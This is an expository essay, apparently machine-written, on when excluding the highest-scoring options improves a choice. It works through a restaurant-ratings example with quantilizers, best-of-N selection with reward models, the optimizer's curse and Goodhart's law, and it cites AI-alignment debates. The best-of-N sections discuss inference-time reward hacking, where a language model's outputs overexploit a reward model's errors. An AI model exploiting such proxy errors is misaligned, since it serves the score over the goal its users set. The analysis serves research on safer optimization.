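# When excluding the best-looking options raises true expected value

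## The choice problem and the exact condition for trimming to help

People who must choose among many options often rank them by a score that only approximates their true value. An employer ranks applicants by a test, a foundation ranks grant proposals by reviewers' marks, and a traveller ranks restaurants by online ratings. The natural rule is to take the option with the highest score, or one of the highest. Trimming means first excluding some share of the highest-scoring options and then choosing from the rest. This can raise the expected true value of the choice when the very highest scores come largely from mistakes or manipulation, but it can also discard the best options. The result depends on how score and true value are related across the pool and on how the chooser picks from it.

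### A visitor and a thousand restaurants

A visitor to a city is choosing among 1,000 restaurants, the options, with the help of one ratings site. Before seeing any ratings, the visitor is equally likely to choose any restaurant. This starting distribution over the options is the *base distribution*. It can also be uneven, as with a visitor who never leaves the old town and so has a base distribution with all its weight there. The site rates each restaurant from 0 to 10, and this rating is the *score*, U. The *true value*, V, is how much the visitor would enjoy a meal there on the same scale, which nobody can observe before the meal. The *error* is U − V, so a restaurant with a rating of 9.6 and a meal worth 6 has an error of 3.6.

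The visitor cannot know V for any one restaurant, but can ask what restaurants with a given rating are worth on average. The answer, for every rating u, is the *value curve*:

m(u) = E[V | U = u]

The 2023 *AISC team report*, by a team at the research programme AI Safety Camp, uses the same notation and treats the height of this curve, not the score, as the thing a well-informed chooser should maximize. One expects the curve to rise over most of its length, since better restaurants tend to get better ratings. But if most places with a 9.9 have eleven reviews each, nine of them by the owner's relatives, the curve turns down at the end. A *reversal* is a range of scores over which the value curve falls as the score rises. Reversals can also occur at middling scores, as in the team's example with three sources of error, each with its own mean.

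All the ways of choosing discussed below use only the order of the scores, so the visitor can replace each rating with its rank, the share of the base distribution that scores lower, without affecting the choice. Ranks run from 0 to 1, and a restaurant at rank 0.99 scores higher than 99% of the city's restaurants. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* when they assume that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. From here on, u is a rank and m(u) is the value curve plotted against rank.

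One more quantity does most of the work. The *top-share average*, A(t), is the expected true value of an option drawn at random from the top share t by score:

A(t) = (1/t) × ∫ m(u) du, with u running from 1 − t to 1

So A(0.01) is the average true value of the ten best-rated restaurants, and A(1) is the average for the whole city. In *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021) study scores that rank patients or customers for a treatment, where the true value is how much each person benefits. They plot A(t) − A(1), the advantage of the top share over everybody, and call it the targeting operator characteristic. If forty restaurants share a perfect 10 and the top share has room for only ten, their method averages over every possible order of the forty.

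### Three ways of choosing

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the highest score. Statisticians call the true value of the option at a given rank the "concomitant" of that rank. *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* (2023) defines the term and notes a revival of interest in the idea because of its use in selection procedures. *The Borel-Cantelli Lemma for Markov Sequences of Events* (2013) traces the idea to papers by David in 1973 and Bhattacharya in 1974. A visitor who excludes the ten top-rated restaurants and then chooses the highest-rated one left ends up at the eleventh. Trimming helps exactly when the eleventh restaurant has a higher expected true value than the top-rated one, regardless of the values of the other restaurants.

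A more cautious visitor draws at random from the top share q, say the hundred best-rated restaurants. This rule is a *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed for AI systems as a milder alternative to agents that maximize. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a system that picks a random action from the top n% of some distribution, sorted by expected utility. The distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The expected true value of the visitor's draw is A(q). After trimming the top share t, the visitor draws from the band between t and q, for example from restaurants 11 to 100.

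The last rule, *best-of-N*, is to draw N options at random from the base distribution and take the one with the highest score. The visitor who looks up eight random restaurants and goes to the best-rated one is using this rule. It is also a standard way to get better answers from a language model. The model writes N answers to the same question, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. A commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, describes best-of-N as simpler to build than a quantilizer and almost as good. Trimming here means removing the top share t from the base distribution before drawing the N options, so that no option with a rank above 1 − t can be drawn.

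### The condition

Suppose the visitor draws from the top share q and considers excluding the top share t, with t smaller than q. The pool then has two parts. The options to be excluded have weight t and average value A(t). The options that would remain have weight q − t and some average value R. Together they make up the whole pool:

q × A(q) = t × A(t) + (q − t) × R

Without trimming the visitor gets A(q) and with trimming R. Solving for R and subtracting A(q) gives the change:

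R − A(q) = [t / (q − t)] × [A(q) − A(t)]

The fraction in front is always positive, so the second bracket determines the sign. Trimming raises expected true value exactly when A(t) is less than A(q), that is, when tightening the cutoff from q to t would lower the average true value of the options that pass.

This derivation uses only arithmetic on averages, so it holds without assuming bell curves, a particular size of error, or any relationship between errors and true value. A chooser who cannot see V does need assumptions to decide whether A(t) is below A(q). Trimming changes the expected value by the gap between these two averages multiplied by t/(q − t). For a pool of the top 10% and a trim of the top 1%, this fraction is one ninth, so a one-point gap changes the result by about 0.11 points. Small trims from a wide pool therefore do little good or harm.

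Here is a city in which trimming works. The ten best-rated restaurants have bought their reviews and are worth 2 on average. The next ninety are honest and worth 5. A draw from the top hundred is worth

(10 × 2 + 90 × 5) / 100 = 4.7

Excluding the top ten leaves restaurants worth 5. The formula agrees: one ninth of 4.7 − 2 is 0.3.

In another city the ten best-rated restaurants are worth 5, the next ten 6 and the eighty after that only 2. The value curve falls at the top, from 6 to 5, so there is a reversal exactly where the visitor would look for one. A draw from the top hundred is worth

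(10 × 5 + 10 × 6 + 80 × 2) / 100 = 2.7

and after trimming the top ten it is worth (60 + 160) / 90, or about 2.44. Trimming has made the visitor worse off. The ten excluded restaurants were a little worse than the ten just below them and a great deal better than most of the pool, and it is the pool that counts.

A reversal is therefore not sufficient for trimming to help, but it is necessary. If the value curve never falls, every option in the top t has an expected value at least as high as every option below it, so A(t) cannot be less than A(q). Yadlowsky and colleagues likewise note that when expected benefit never decreases with the score, the advantage of the top share never increases as the share widens. Some models of selection assume that value follows rank. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (2025), on firms that hire from an algorithm's ranking,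 requires that a candidate's expected value fall with every step down the list. A firm in that model may have to pass over the top candidate because the candidate is busy, but it never gains by doing so because the candidate ranks too high.

Trimming did harm in the earlier city because the visitor drew from a wide pool, the top hundred restaurants. If the visitor draws from the top twenty instead, the average is 5.5, and excluding the top ten raises it to 6. A visitor who always takes the top scorer gains more, going from 5 to 6. The same ten exclusions therefore help these two visitors and hurt the one who draws from the top hundred. Whether the top of a ranking is "bad" depends on what it is compared with, which for a draw from the top share q is the average of that whole share.

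The size of the cut also matters. Suppose the top 1% of options are worth 5 each, the next 5% are worth nothing and the next 4% are worth 4 each. A draw from this top 10% is worth 2.1 on average. Excluding the top 1% lowers the average to about 1.8, but excluding the top 6% raises it to 4. In general, moving the cutoff a little further down helps as long as the options right at the cutoff are worth less than the average of those remaining below it. A chooser who stops after a small cut lowers the average can therefore miss a larger cut that would raise it.

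### Best-of-N and the pull of the top

Best-of-N has no fixed pool, so the inequality between A(t) and A(q) does not apply to it directly. Every option in the base distribution can win, and those with high ranks win more often. How much more often is easy to work out. Take one of the N options drawn, and let its rank be u. It wins if the other N − 1 all rank lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N could be the winner, which brings in a factor of N. And since the rule looks at nothing except ranks, a winner with rank u has expected true value m(u), like any other option with that rank. Write B(N) for the expected true value of the best-of-N choice. Then

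B(N) = ∫ m(u) × N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove this identity and base their whole analysis of best-of-N on it. They note that the result is standard and credit Khalaf and colleagues with the framework. Best-of-N averages the value curve with a weight of N·u^(N−1) on rank u. When N = 1, all ranks have equal weight, and the visitor gets the city's average. As N grows, the weight shifts from the lower ranks towards 1. The winner's average rank is N/(N+1). *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$* (2026) uses this formula as the theoretical curve for its measurements on pools of 960 model responses. The chance that the winner comes from the top share t is 1 − (1 − t)^N. For the top 1%, that is 9.6% when N is 10 and 47% when N is 64, which Gui and colleagues describe as half of the selection at N = 64 falling above the 99th percentile.

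If the chooser strikes out the top share t, the winner's rank is (1 − t) times what it would have been, and the expected true value becomes the average of m((1 − t)u) with the same weight as before. At N = 1, this gives the inequality already derived, with the whole city as the pool. Trimming helps if the average true value of the top share t is below the overall average. For very large N, trimming helps if the value curve is higher just below the cutoff than at the very top, which is the same comparison a top-scorer visitor makes. For values of N in between, whether trimming helps can depend on N.

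It does change in the city where the top 1% is worth 5 and the next 1% is worth 6, if every other restaurant is worth 2:

| N | Average rank of winner | Chance that the winner is from the top 1% | Expected true value, no trimming | Expected true value, top 1% excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.0% | 2.07 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 9.6% | 2.64 | 2.39 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 47.4% | 4.43 | 3.91 |
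| 200 | 0.995 | 86.6% | 5.06 | 5.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 6.00 |

The exclusion does harm up to N = 136, because it halves the number of good restaurants and so raises the chance that the visitor finds none of them. At N = 64 that chance rises from 27% to 52%, and ending up at a restaurant worth 2 loses far more than the one point gained by eating at a 6 instead of a 5. The exclusion helps from N = 137, because by then the visitor will probably find a good restaurant either way, and the exclusion steers the choice to the better ten.

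Without trimming, expected true value in this city peaks near N = 205 and then slips back towards 5, so a visitor who keeps looking up more restaurants eventually does slightly worse. Gui and colleagues explain such declines with a second identity. An extra draw changes the outcome only if it beats the current best, and the gain is then the change in the value curve between the old rank and the new one. The chance that the current best ranks below a given u and the extra draw ranks above it is u^N × (1 − u), which is largest at u = N/(N+1). The effect of each further draw therefore depends almost entirely on the value curve near the current winner's rank. An extra draw can lower the expected value only if the curve falls somewhere, and the decline appears only once N is large enough for the winner's rank to get there. Gui and colleagues also show that a change to the value curve that affects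 only the top share δ can move the result by at most N × δ times the range of true values. A defect in the top 0.01% of options hardly matters to a visitor who looks up a hundred of them, but it can largely determine the result at N = 50,000.

The two papers disagree about how often expected true value under best-of-N can change direction as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it turns at most once, so it can only rise, fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that it turns no more often than the value curve does. The weaker result is correct, and a counterexample shows that the stronger one fails in general. Suppose the bottom 90% of options are worth 0, the next 9% are worth 10, the next 0.99% are worth 0 and the top 0.01% are worth 10. Expected true value is 0.9 at N = 1, about 7 at N = 20, about 0.55 at N = 500 and 9.9 at N =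 50,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. Khalaf and colleagues' four possibilities do hold when the value curve turns at most once. A chooser who doesn't know the curve can't assume from the first improvement or decline that expected true value will keep moving in that direction.

### "Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end?"

Alex Altair posed nearly this problem on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. A quantilizer is meant to avoid the strange, extreme actions that a maximizer would find, but it still draws from the very top of the ranking, where those actions are most likely to be. Altair asked why it shouldn't cut off that part too and draw from between the 90th and 99th percentiles. In the terms used here, that is a pool with q = 10% and a trim of t = 1%. By the inequality above, this trim raises expected true value if the top 1% of actions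 is worth less on average than the top 10%.

The standard quantilizer does not make that comparison, because its guarantee concerns worst cases and assumes nothing about where in the ranking the bad actions lie. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* makes a different assumption about how far the score can be trusted, and derives an optimal rule that sometimes excludes the highest-scoring actions. AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* says that doing so would probably make something like a quantilizer safer, but that one probably cannot prove this without many extra assumptions about the utility function or the distribution of actions. That is fair, but for expected true value one extra assumption is enough, namely that A(t) is below A(q), though it is difficult to justify.

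A commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers* proposed a slightly different rule, drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the 90th to the 100th. This keeps the pool the same size but shifts it down, so it raises the average value exactly when the options it adds, between the 85th and 90th percentiles, are worth more on average than the top 5% it removes. It can fail where plain trimming succeeds. In the city with the bought reviews, shifting the pool down by ten restaurants replaces ten that are worth 2 with those in places 101 to 110. If these are worth only 1, the average drops from 4.7 to 4.6, whereas excluding the top ten without replacing them raises it to 5. The person who replied to the commenter was doubtful for a related reason, expecting that in most cases the lower band would contain bad actions too.

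## Why regression to the mean alone does not justify trimming

The best-rated restaurant in a city is probably worse than its rating. A rating reflects both the food and the restaurant's luck with reviewers, and restaurants at the top of the list tend to have had good luck. This shortfall is an instance of *regression to the mean*, and it does not by itself justify trimming the top of the list. Trimming can help only if the higher-rated restaurants are worse on average than the lower-rated ones. Suppose that restaurants rated 9.6 deserve an 8 on average and restaurants rated 9 deserve a 7.7. A visitor who expects a 9.6 will be disappointed, but will still do best by choosing a restaurant with that rating.

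### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this disappointment in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several alternatives and recommends the one with the highest estimate. It assumes that each estimate is unbiased, so its error averages zero whatever the true values are. The optimizer's curse is that the highest estimate is still too high on average, because an overestimate helps an alternative come first.

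In their simplest example, three alternatives are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation (s.d.) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that alternative should expect a disappointment of 0.85. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two alternatives and 1.54 with ten. But no choice in this example is a bad one, since all the alternatives are worth the same.

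The choice matters when the alternatives are worth −1, 0 and 1. The highest estimate then belongs to the best alternative 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, an error that *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces to the simulation.) Choosing the alternative with the second-highest estimate to avoid this disappointment would lower the expected value by at least 0.46. That runner-up is worth 0 on average, because reversing every sign leaves the same three values and keeps the runner-up in second place. The alternative with the highest estimate is worth at least 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 on average, even if every wrong choice lands on the worst one.

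The curse requires very little, as a short proof in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, makes clear. Compare the top scorer with the option that is truly best, which may or may not be the same one:

top scorer's score − top scorer's value ≥ top scorer's score − best option's value ≥ best option's score − best option's value

The first inequality holds because the best option is worth at least as much as the top scorer, and the second because the top scorer's score is at least as high as the best option's. The last expression is the error of an option chosen by its true value alone, so it averages zero. The top scorer's error must therefore average zero or more. The proof allows for a lower-ranked option being better than the top scorer, but otherwise doesn't compare their values.

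Errors that all the options share weaken the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for one oil field, whose estimates may all depend on the same guess about the amount of oil. In their illustration, two equally good alternatives each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. At least one estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they always coincide, in which case the curse disappears. An error that moves every estimate by the same amount can make the forecast badly wrong without changing the ranking.

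In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman attributes the curse to the forecast. A naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions will yield is too optimistic, but the decisions themselves aren't bad. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) gives an identity that separates the error in the forecast from the loss due to the decision. It applies to experiments in which a firm tries several versions of something, such as a web page, and adopts the one with the best average result. The winner's estimate exceeds the winner's true value by one amount and the true value of the best version by another. The first amount minus the second is the *regret*, the value the firm loses by not adopting the best version.

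Regret depends only on which version the firm adopts, so a correction that lowers the winner's estimate without changing the winner does not affect regret. Based on their simulations, Berman and colleagues recommend correcting the estimate when the firm wants to predict how the winner will perform, unless the versions differ a great deal. To minimize regret, they recommend using the uncorrected averages whenever the versions differ at all.

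### Normal values and normal errors

Suppose each option's true value comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and s.d. 1, and its score adds an independent normal error with the same mean and s.d. Write s for the numerical score, since u already stands for a rank. Half of the variance of the scores comes from true value and half from error, and the expected true value of an option is half its score:

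E[V | U = s] = s/2

The top scorer among 100 such options has an average score of 3.55 but an average true value of 1.77, so half its apparent value is missing, which is a severe case of the curse. It is still the best pick, because the runner-up scores about 3.04 on average and has a true value of 1.52. The option that is truly best has an average value of 2.51. In the terms of the identity above, the winner's score overestimates its own value by 1.77 and the best option's value by 1.04, and the difference, 0.73, is the regret. No rule based only on the scores can reduce that regret, and picking the runner-up adds another 0.25 to it.

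A chooser who draws from the top 10% gets 1.24 on average. The top 1% averages 1.88, so trimming it lowers the chooser's expected value by one ninth of the difference, to 1.17.

Larger errors do not alter the verdict. If true value has variance σ_V² and the error has variance σ_E², and true values average 0, then

E[V | U = s] = s × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

Expected true value is a fraction of the score, and that fraction is the slope of expected value plotted against score. A slope below 1 means that high scores overstate true value, but higher-scoring options are worse on average only where the slope is below 0. Here the slope lies between 0 and 1 for any amount of noise. With an error s.d. of 3, the top scorer among 100 scores 7.93 and has an expected true value of 0.79. Its score overstates its value tenfold, but it is still the best pick. Trimming the top 1% from the top 10% then lowers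 expected value by only about 0.03, because the scores carry so little information that it hardly matters which options the chooser discards.

### When some scores are more reliable than others

So far every score has regressed by the same proportion, which leaves the order unchanged. A ratings site usually also shows how many reviews each restaurant has, which can change the order. In the same units as before, true values average 0 with an s.d. of 1. Suppose a single reviewer's mark has an error s.d. of 3. If reviewers err independently, the average of 36 marks has an error s.d. of 0.5. A restaurant that scores 5 on one review then has an expected true value of 5/(1 + 9) = 0.5, while one that scores 2 on 36 reviews has an expected true value of 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6. The visitor should choose the second restaurant, although its score is less than half as high.

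In a hypothetical list of 100 restaurants, half have one review each and half have 36. Within either group, a higher score always means a higher expected value. Across the whole list, however, expected value rises to 0.78 at a score of about 1.9, falls to 0.43 at about 3.9, and then climbs by only a tenth of a point for each extra point of score. Between those two scores, the share of restaurants with 36 reviews drops from 44% to about 1%. The reversal comes from ranking the two groups together as if their scores were equally reliable, not from biased or bought reviews.

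The top scorer in this city is nearly always a single-review restaurant with a score around 7.1, worth 0.7 to the visitor. Excluding the sixteen highest scorers and taking the next one raises that value only slightly, to a little under 0.8.

Smith and Winkler recommend ranking by *posterior mean*, an option's expected true value given both its estimate and what was reasonable to believe beforehand. Here this means multiplying single-review scores by 0.1 and 36-review scores by 0.8. The new top scorer is nearly always a restaurant with 36 reviews, with an expected true value of about 2.0. Trimming could not come close to this, because a score cutoff discards the few well-reviewed restaurants with very high scores and keeps every single-review restaurant just below the cutoff.

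Re-ranking can help even when all the scores are equally reliable. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives an example in which true values again have an s.d. of 1, but every error is either +10 or −10 with even odds. The scores then fall into two clusters that almost never overlap, so a score of 11 means a true value of 1, and a score of −8 means a true value of 2. If half of 100 options have the error +10, the top scorer is the best of those fifty, worth about 2.25 on average. Ranking by posterior mean instead picks the best of all 100, worth about 2.51 on average.

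These corrections require the visitor to know how large the errors tend to be. They are harder to make when the error variances are hidden, because mixing errors with many different variances can produce heavy tails.

### A calibrated score leaves nothing to trim

Posterior means computed from a correct belief are *calibrated scores*. Let K stand for everything the chooser knows, including all the raw scores, and give each option the score C = E[V | K]. Now take any rule that picks an option using only K, with a coin toss if necessary. By the law of iterated expectations, which allows an average to be taken in stages,

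E[V of the pick] = E[ E[V of the pick | K] ] = E[C of the pick] ≤ E[highest C]

The second equality holds because K determines the pick, apart from randomization that is independent of true value. Choosing the option with the highest calibrated score attains the bound on the right, so no other rule can do better in expectation, including any rule that first discards some of the top options. The same equalities show that the expected disappointment is zero, so ranking by posterior mean also removes the optimizer's curse.

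Trimming also does not help a chooser who draws from the top share q of the calibrated ranking or uses best-of-N on it. Among options with a calibrated score of c, the average true value is E[ E[V | K] | C = c ] = c. The value curve against this score is therefore a straight line with slope 1 and has no reversal.

The argument about draws holds even if the scores do not use everything the chooser knows, as long as options with a score of c are worth c on average, at every level of c. A site that rated each restaurant by the average quality of its neighbourhood would meet this condition, even though its ratings would not distinguish between restaurants in the same neighbourhood. A better ranking would be possible, but the visitor could not improve on this one by excluding the top-rated restaurants.

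### Where would a calibrated score come from?

After setting out the Bayesian remedy, Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions would come from. The same doubt started a dispute among researchers in AI design, who discuss it under the name of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people use it to guide decisions. Demski and Garrabrant call the optimizer's curse "regressional Goodhart" and distinguish it from "extremal Goodhart", in which strong selection leads to options where the old correlation between score and value no longer holds. They caution that the Bayesian correction for regressional Goodhart is very often intractable, even though this seems the easier of the two problems. They add that the result deserves trust only if the truth is among the hypotheses the prior covers, a condition called *realizability*.

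In *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, and disputes a similar claim in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The proof above assumes that the chooser's belief is correct. Without that assumption, a Bayesian can repeatedly see estimates come out too high and never correct them. For example, a visitor might allow for lucky reviews but give zero probability to bought ones. After a hundred bad dinners at top-rated restaurants, this visitor will have concluded that luck plays a very large part in ratings, but still won't have considered fraud.

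According to Demski, regressional Goodhart calls for calibrated learning, a procedure that checks estimates against outcomes until they need no further systematic correction. It offers little protection at the extremes, because it only guarantees calibration eventually and the chooser has rarely seen outcomes for extreme scores. This is a serious limitation because those are the scores that trimming concerns. Demski and Garrabrant also ask whether a prior can account for the faults of proposals that somebody has optimized to look good under that prior.

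The AI Safety Camp team reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. An ideal belief would give the chooser calibrated scores, but a real chooser can only estimate that belief, so the resulting posterior means are another proxy for true value. Maximizing them can go wrong in the same way as maximizing the raw score. The chooser could add a further belief about how the first one might be mistaken, but would then have to estimate that too. The team still hopes that a Bayesian correction narrows the gap between the proxy and true value.

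In the city of single-review and 36-review restaurants, that hope can be checked with numbers. Suppose a visitor thinks that single reviews have an error s.d. of 1 when it is really 3, and so multiplies those scores by 0.5 instead of 0.1. The visitor draws from the top 20% of the resulting list, and considers excluding the top 10%:

| Ranked by | Draw from the top 20% | Same draw, top 10% excluded |
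|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Posterior mean, from the mistaken belief | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Posterior mean, from the correct belief | 0.92 | 0.58 |

The mistaken belief brings back a reversal. As the new score increases, value rises to 0.80, dips to 0.69 and then rises again. But the dip is shallow, and excluding the top 10% now does slight harm. Even the best-sized cut, about the top 4%, gains less than 0.01. Although the belief understates the error s.d. by a factor of three, ranking by the new score achieves about two fifths of the improvement that the correct belief would, and removes nearly all of the benefit of trimming. Trimming would help more under worse beliefs. For example, a visitor who thought all ratings equally reliable would end up with the raw ranking.

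Whether trimming can help a chooser with a mistaken belief therefore depends on the kind of mistake. If every restaurant had one review, a visitor who misjudged the error s.d. would shrink all the scores by the same wrong proportion, which wouldn't change their order. A commenter under Demski's post asks why an overestimate should matter if the highest-scoring option is always the best one to take. This kind of mistake doesn't affect the choice. A mistake matters when it varies between options and is worst among those that end up on top. The worry about optimized proposals is a reason to expect that pattern, but trimming helps only if the options at the top are worth less than the average of the pool, and the worry doesn't establish that.

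If a visitor thinks the top ten restaurants probably bought their reviews, the ranking should account for that belief. Those restaurants then have a low expected true value and belong low on the list. Trimming them approximates this better ranking, and it can work well enough if the visitor has no time to make one. A chooser who suspects the top options but can't put any probability on the suspicion has a different problem, for which maxmin expected utility is one proposed rule.

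Ben-Haim offers an alternative that needs no prior. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that would still reach it under the largest error, measured in units of each option's own error scale. An option's largest tolerable error is its score minus the minimum, divided by its error scale. Suppose the error scales are the s.d.s from the earlier example, and the visitor insists on a value of at least 1. The restaurant with a score of 5 then gets (5 − 1)/3, or 1.33, and the well-reviewed one, with a score of 2, gets (2 − 1)/0.5, or 2. The visitor therefore picks the well-reviewed restaurant, and would do so for any minimum below 1.4. The rule penalizes scores for being unreliable but not for being high, so if all the error scales are equal, the visitor picks the top scorer.

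### Armstrong's case for maximizing anyway

Stuart Armstrong, one of the people whose claims Demski set out to dispute, argues in *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) that fully pursuing an uncertain goal can be right even when it looks reckless. In his example, a robot can move one square left or right each turn, and earns 1 for each turn it spends on the correct end square. It thinks the left square is correct with probability 50.1% and the right with probability 49.9%. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, which earns 0.501 per turn in expectation. Moving back and forth to cover both possibilities would earn only 0.25, because the robot would spend half its turns on the square in between.

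Armstrong points out that someone who cared only about the right square would have approved the policy before learning which square was more likely, even though the policy seems to ignore a possibility that is almost as likely as not. The 0.2-point difference in probability is a poor guide to the truth, but acting on it is still better than any of the alternatives. As with calibrated scores, a weak preference for the top option is enough reason to choose it, provided that the preference is correct on average.

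Armstrong argues that people fear such behaviour because they know something about their goals that the robot's belief leaves out. He lists conditions under which the fear would be misplaced. The robot must average over the possible goals, weighted by their probability, rather than adopt only the most likely one. The true goal must be among the candidates, with no penalty on its probability. The goals must be on a common scale, so that one that allows enormous values doesn't outweigh the rest. If each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the last, the robot's belief must include that.

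Armstrong says the condition about the true goal is the hardest to meet. People tend to specify goals too simply, and a learning process that favours simple hypotheses will then give the true goal too little weight. Here Armstrong nearly concedes Demski's point about realizability, and in a comment under Demski's post he agrees that realizability is necessary and that extra information about uncertainty reduces the Goodhart problem. The two are less sure whether such information can remove the problem.

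Demski and Armstrong disagree about how much weight the true goal needs. Demski thinks that in the worst case only a weight above one half guarantees it any consideration. Suppose the true goal gets a weight of 40% and a false one gets 60%. An option worth 10 by the false goal and 0 by the true one has a mixed score of 6, while an option worth 0 by the false goal and 10 by the true one has a mixed score of 4. The chooser therefore picks the first option and gets nothing of true value. Armstrong replies that this assumes value is roughly linear in the resources devoted to it. If losing some key ingredient would be very bad by the true goal, even a modest weight on that goal will limit the damage.

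Much also depends on which compromises are available. In a variation on the robot example, Armstrong adds a square that is worth 0.7 if the left goal is correct and 0.5 if the right one is. Its expected value is 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5, or about 0.60, so a robot that maximizes expected value chooses it over either extreme without needing a rule against extreme options. If the available compromise instead scores 1.5 by one goal and −0.1 by the other, its expected value is about 0.70 and the robot chooses that too, even though the result is worse by the second goal than if the robot had done nothing.

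Armstrong's argument applies to choosers who will learn nothing more. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah says that choosers who can gather information about the true goal almost always do worse if they settle on the most likely or the average goal and optimize that. The restaurant with a score of 5 on one review is worth only 0.5 in expectation, but further reviews could change that estimate, and a visitor who excludes the restaurant for scoring too high will never learn whether they do. If five reviewers gave it an average of 5, it would be worth 5/(1 + 9/5), or about 1.8, and the visitor should prefer it to the restaurant with 36 reviews and a score of 2.

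## Conditions that rule trimming out, and how easily they fail

Trimming can raise expected true value only if the value curve falls somewhere, and a chooser who cannot observe true values needs an assumption to rule that out. Five assumptions about how scores and true values are related form a ladder, in which each implies the one below it:

| Condition | Meaning | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
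| Monotone likelihood ratio | The higher the score, the more it favours any larger true value over any smaller one | Gains from preferring lower scores, for any utility that increases with true value and any mix of true values in the base distribution |
| First-order stochastic dominance | A higher score never lowers the chance that true value exceeds a given level | The same gains, but only for the actual mix of true values |
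| Rising value curve | A higher score never lowers expected true value | Gains in expected true value from preferring lower scores |
| Rising cutoff average | A stricter cutoff never lowers the average true value of the options that pass | Gains in expected true value from trimming the top of the full ranking |
| Positive correlation | Higher scores tend to go with higher true values overall | Nothing |

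"Preferring lower scores" here means replacing some options in the pool with an equal number of lower-scoring ones. The cutoff average is E[V | U ≥ u], which is the top-share average A(t) with t = 1 − u. It never falls as the cutoff u rises if A(t) never increases as t grows.

### From correlation up to dominance

Suppose that 990 of a city's 1,000 restaurants have true values that rise steadily with rank, from 0 to 9.9, and that the top ten bought their reviews and are worth 4 each. The correlation between rank and true value is about 0.98. The top ten are nevertheless worth less than the city's average of 4.94, and excluding them helps every visitor, whether the visitor draws from a top share, uses best-of-N or takes the top scorer. A formula for the covariance explains why such a high correlation gives no protection:

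Cov(V, U) = ∫ t × [A(t) − A(1)] dt, with t running from 0 to 1

The formula follows from writing an option's rank as the share of all cutoffs that the option passes. Each cutoff then contributes the covariance between true value and passing, which is t × [A(t) − A(1)]. Because of the factor t, the narrow top shares that matter most for trimming hardly affect the correlation. The formula also proves the lowest step of the ladder, because if A(t) never increases as t increases, A(t) − A(1) is never negative, and the correlation is positive unless all top shares have the same average.

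Trimming a top-share pool helps only when A(t) is less than A(q), so a rising cutoff average is exactly the condition that rules it out.

The same condition rules out trimming for a visitor who takes the top scorer. If the average never increases as the share widens, each restaurant is worth at most the average of those above it, so none is worth more than the top one. The condition also rules out trimming for best-of-N, which is equivalent to picking a top share s at random and then drawing one option from it. (The weight N·u^(N−1) rises with rank, and any rising weight is a mixture of flat weights on top shares.) After a trim of t, the draw comes from the band between t and t + s(1 − t). The band is worth no more than the whole top share t + s(1 − t), because trimming a top-share pool doesn't help. That share is wider than s, so it is worth at most A(s), and the trim gains nothing for any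 s.

A rising value curve implies a rising cutoff average, as shown earlier, but the cutoff average can rise even when the value curve does not rise throughout. Suppose the ten best-rated restaurants are worth 6, the next ten 3, the ten after that 4 and the rest 2. The average is 6 for the top ten, 4.5 for the top twenty and 4.33 for the top thirty, and it keeps falling as more restaurants are included. Trimming the top of this list never helps, even though the value curve has a reversal. But if the ten best-rated restaurants are fully booked, a visitor choosing from the next twenty gets 3.5 on average and can raise this to 4 by excluding the better-rated half. If the value curve were rising, trimming would not help this visitor.

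Dominance implies a rising value curve because the mean of a nonnegative quantity is the area under its exceedance probabilities:

E[V | U = u] = ∫ P(V > v | U = u) dv, with v running from 0 upwards

If the chance that true value exceeds any given threshold never falls as the score rises, mean true value never falls either. This also holds when values can be negative, though the proof then needs a second integral. The converse is false, because the mean can rise while some of these chances fall. For example, if restaurants rated 8 are always worth 5, and those rated 9 are worth 10 with probability 60% and 0 otherwise, the mean rises from 5 to 6 between the two ratings, but the chance of a meal worth more than 4 drops from 100% to 60%.

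### Milgrom's condition and the highest signal

The top step comes from *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981). Milgrom calls one signal more favourable than another if, for every prior that leaves some uncertainty, it leads to a dominating distribution of the unknown quantity. In the restaurant setting, a signal is a score and the prior is the mix of true values in the base distribution. Milgrom proves that higher signals are always more favourable if and only if the likelihood ratio is monotone.

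The proof is short. Write f(s | v) for the density of score s among restaurants worth v, and take scores x > y and true values v > w. The likelihood-ratio condition is

f(x | v) / f(x | w) ≥ f(y | v) / f(y | w)

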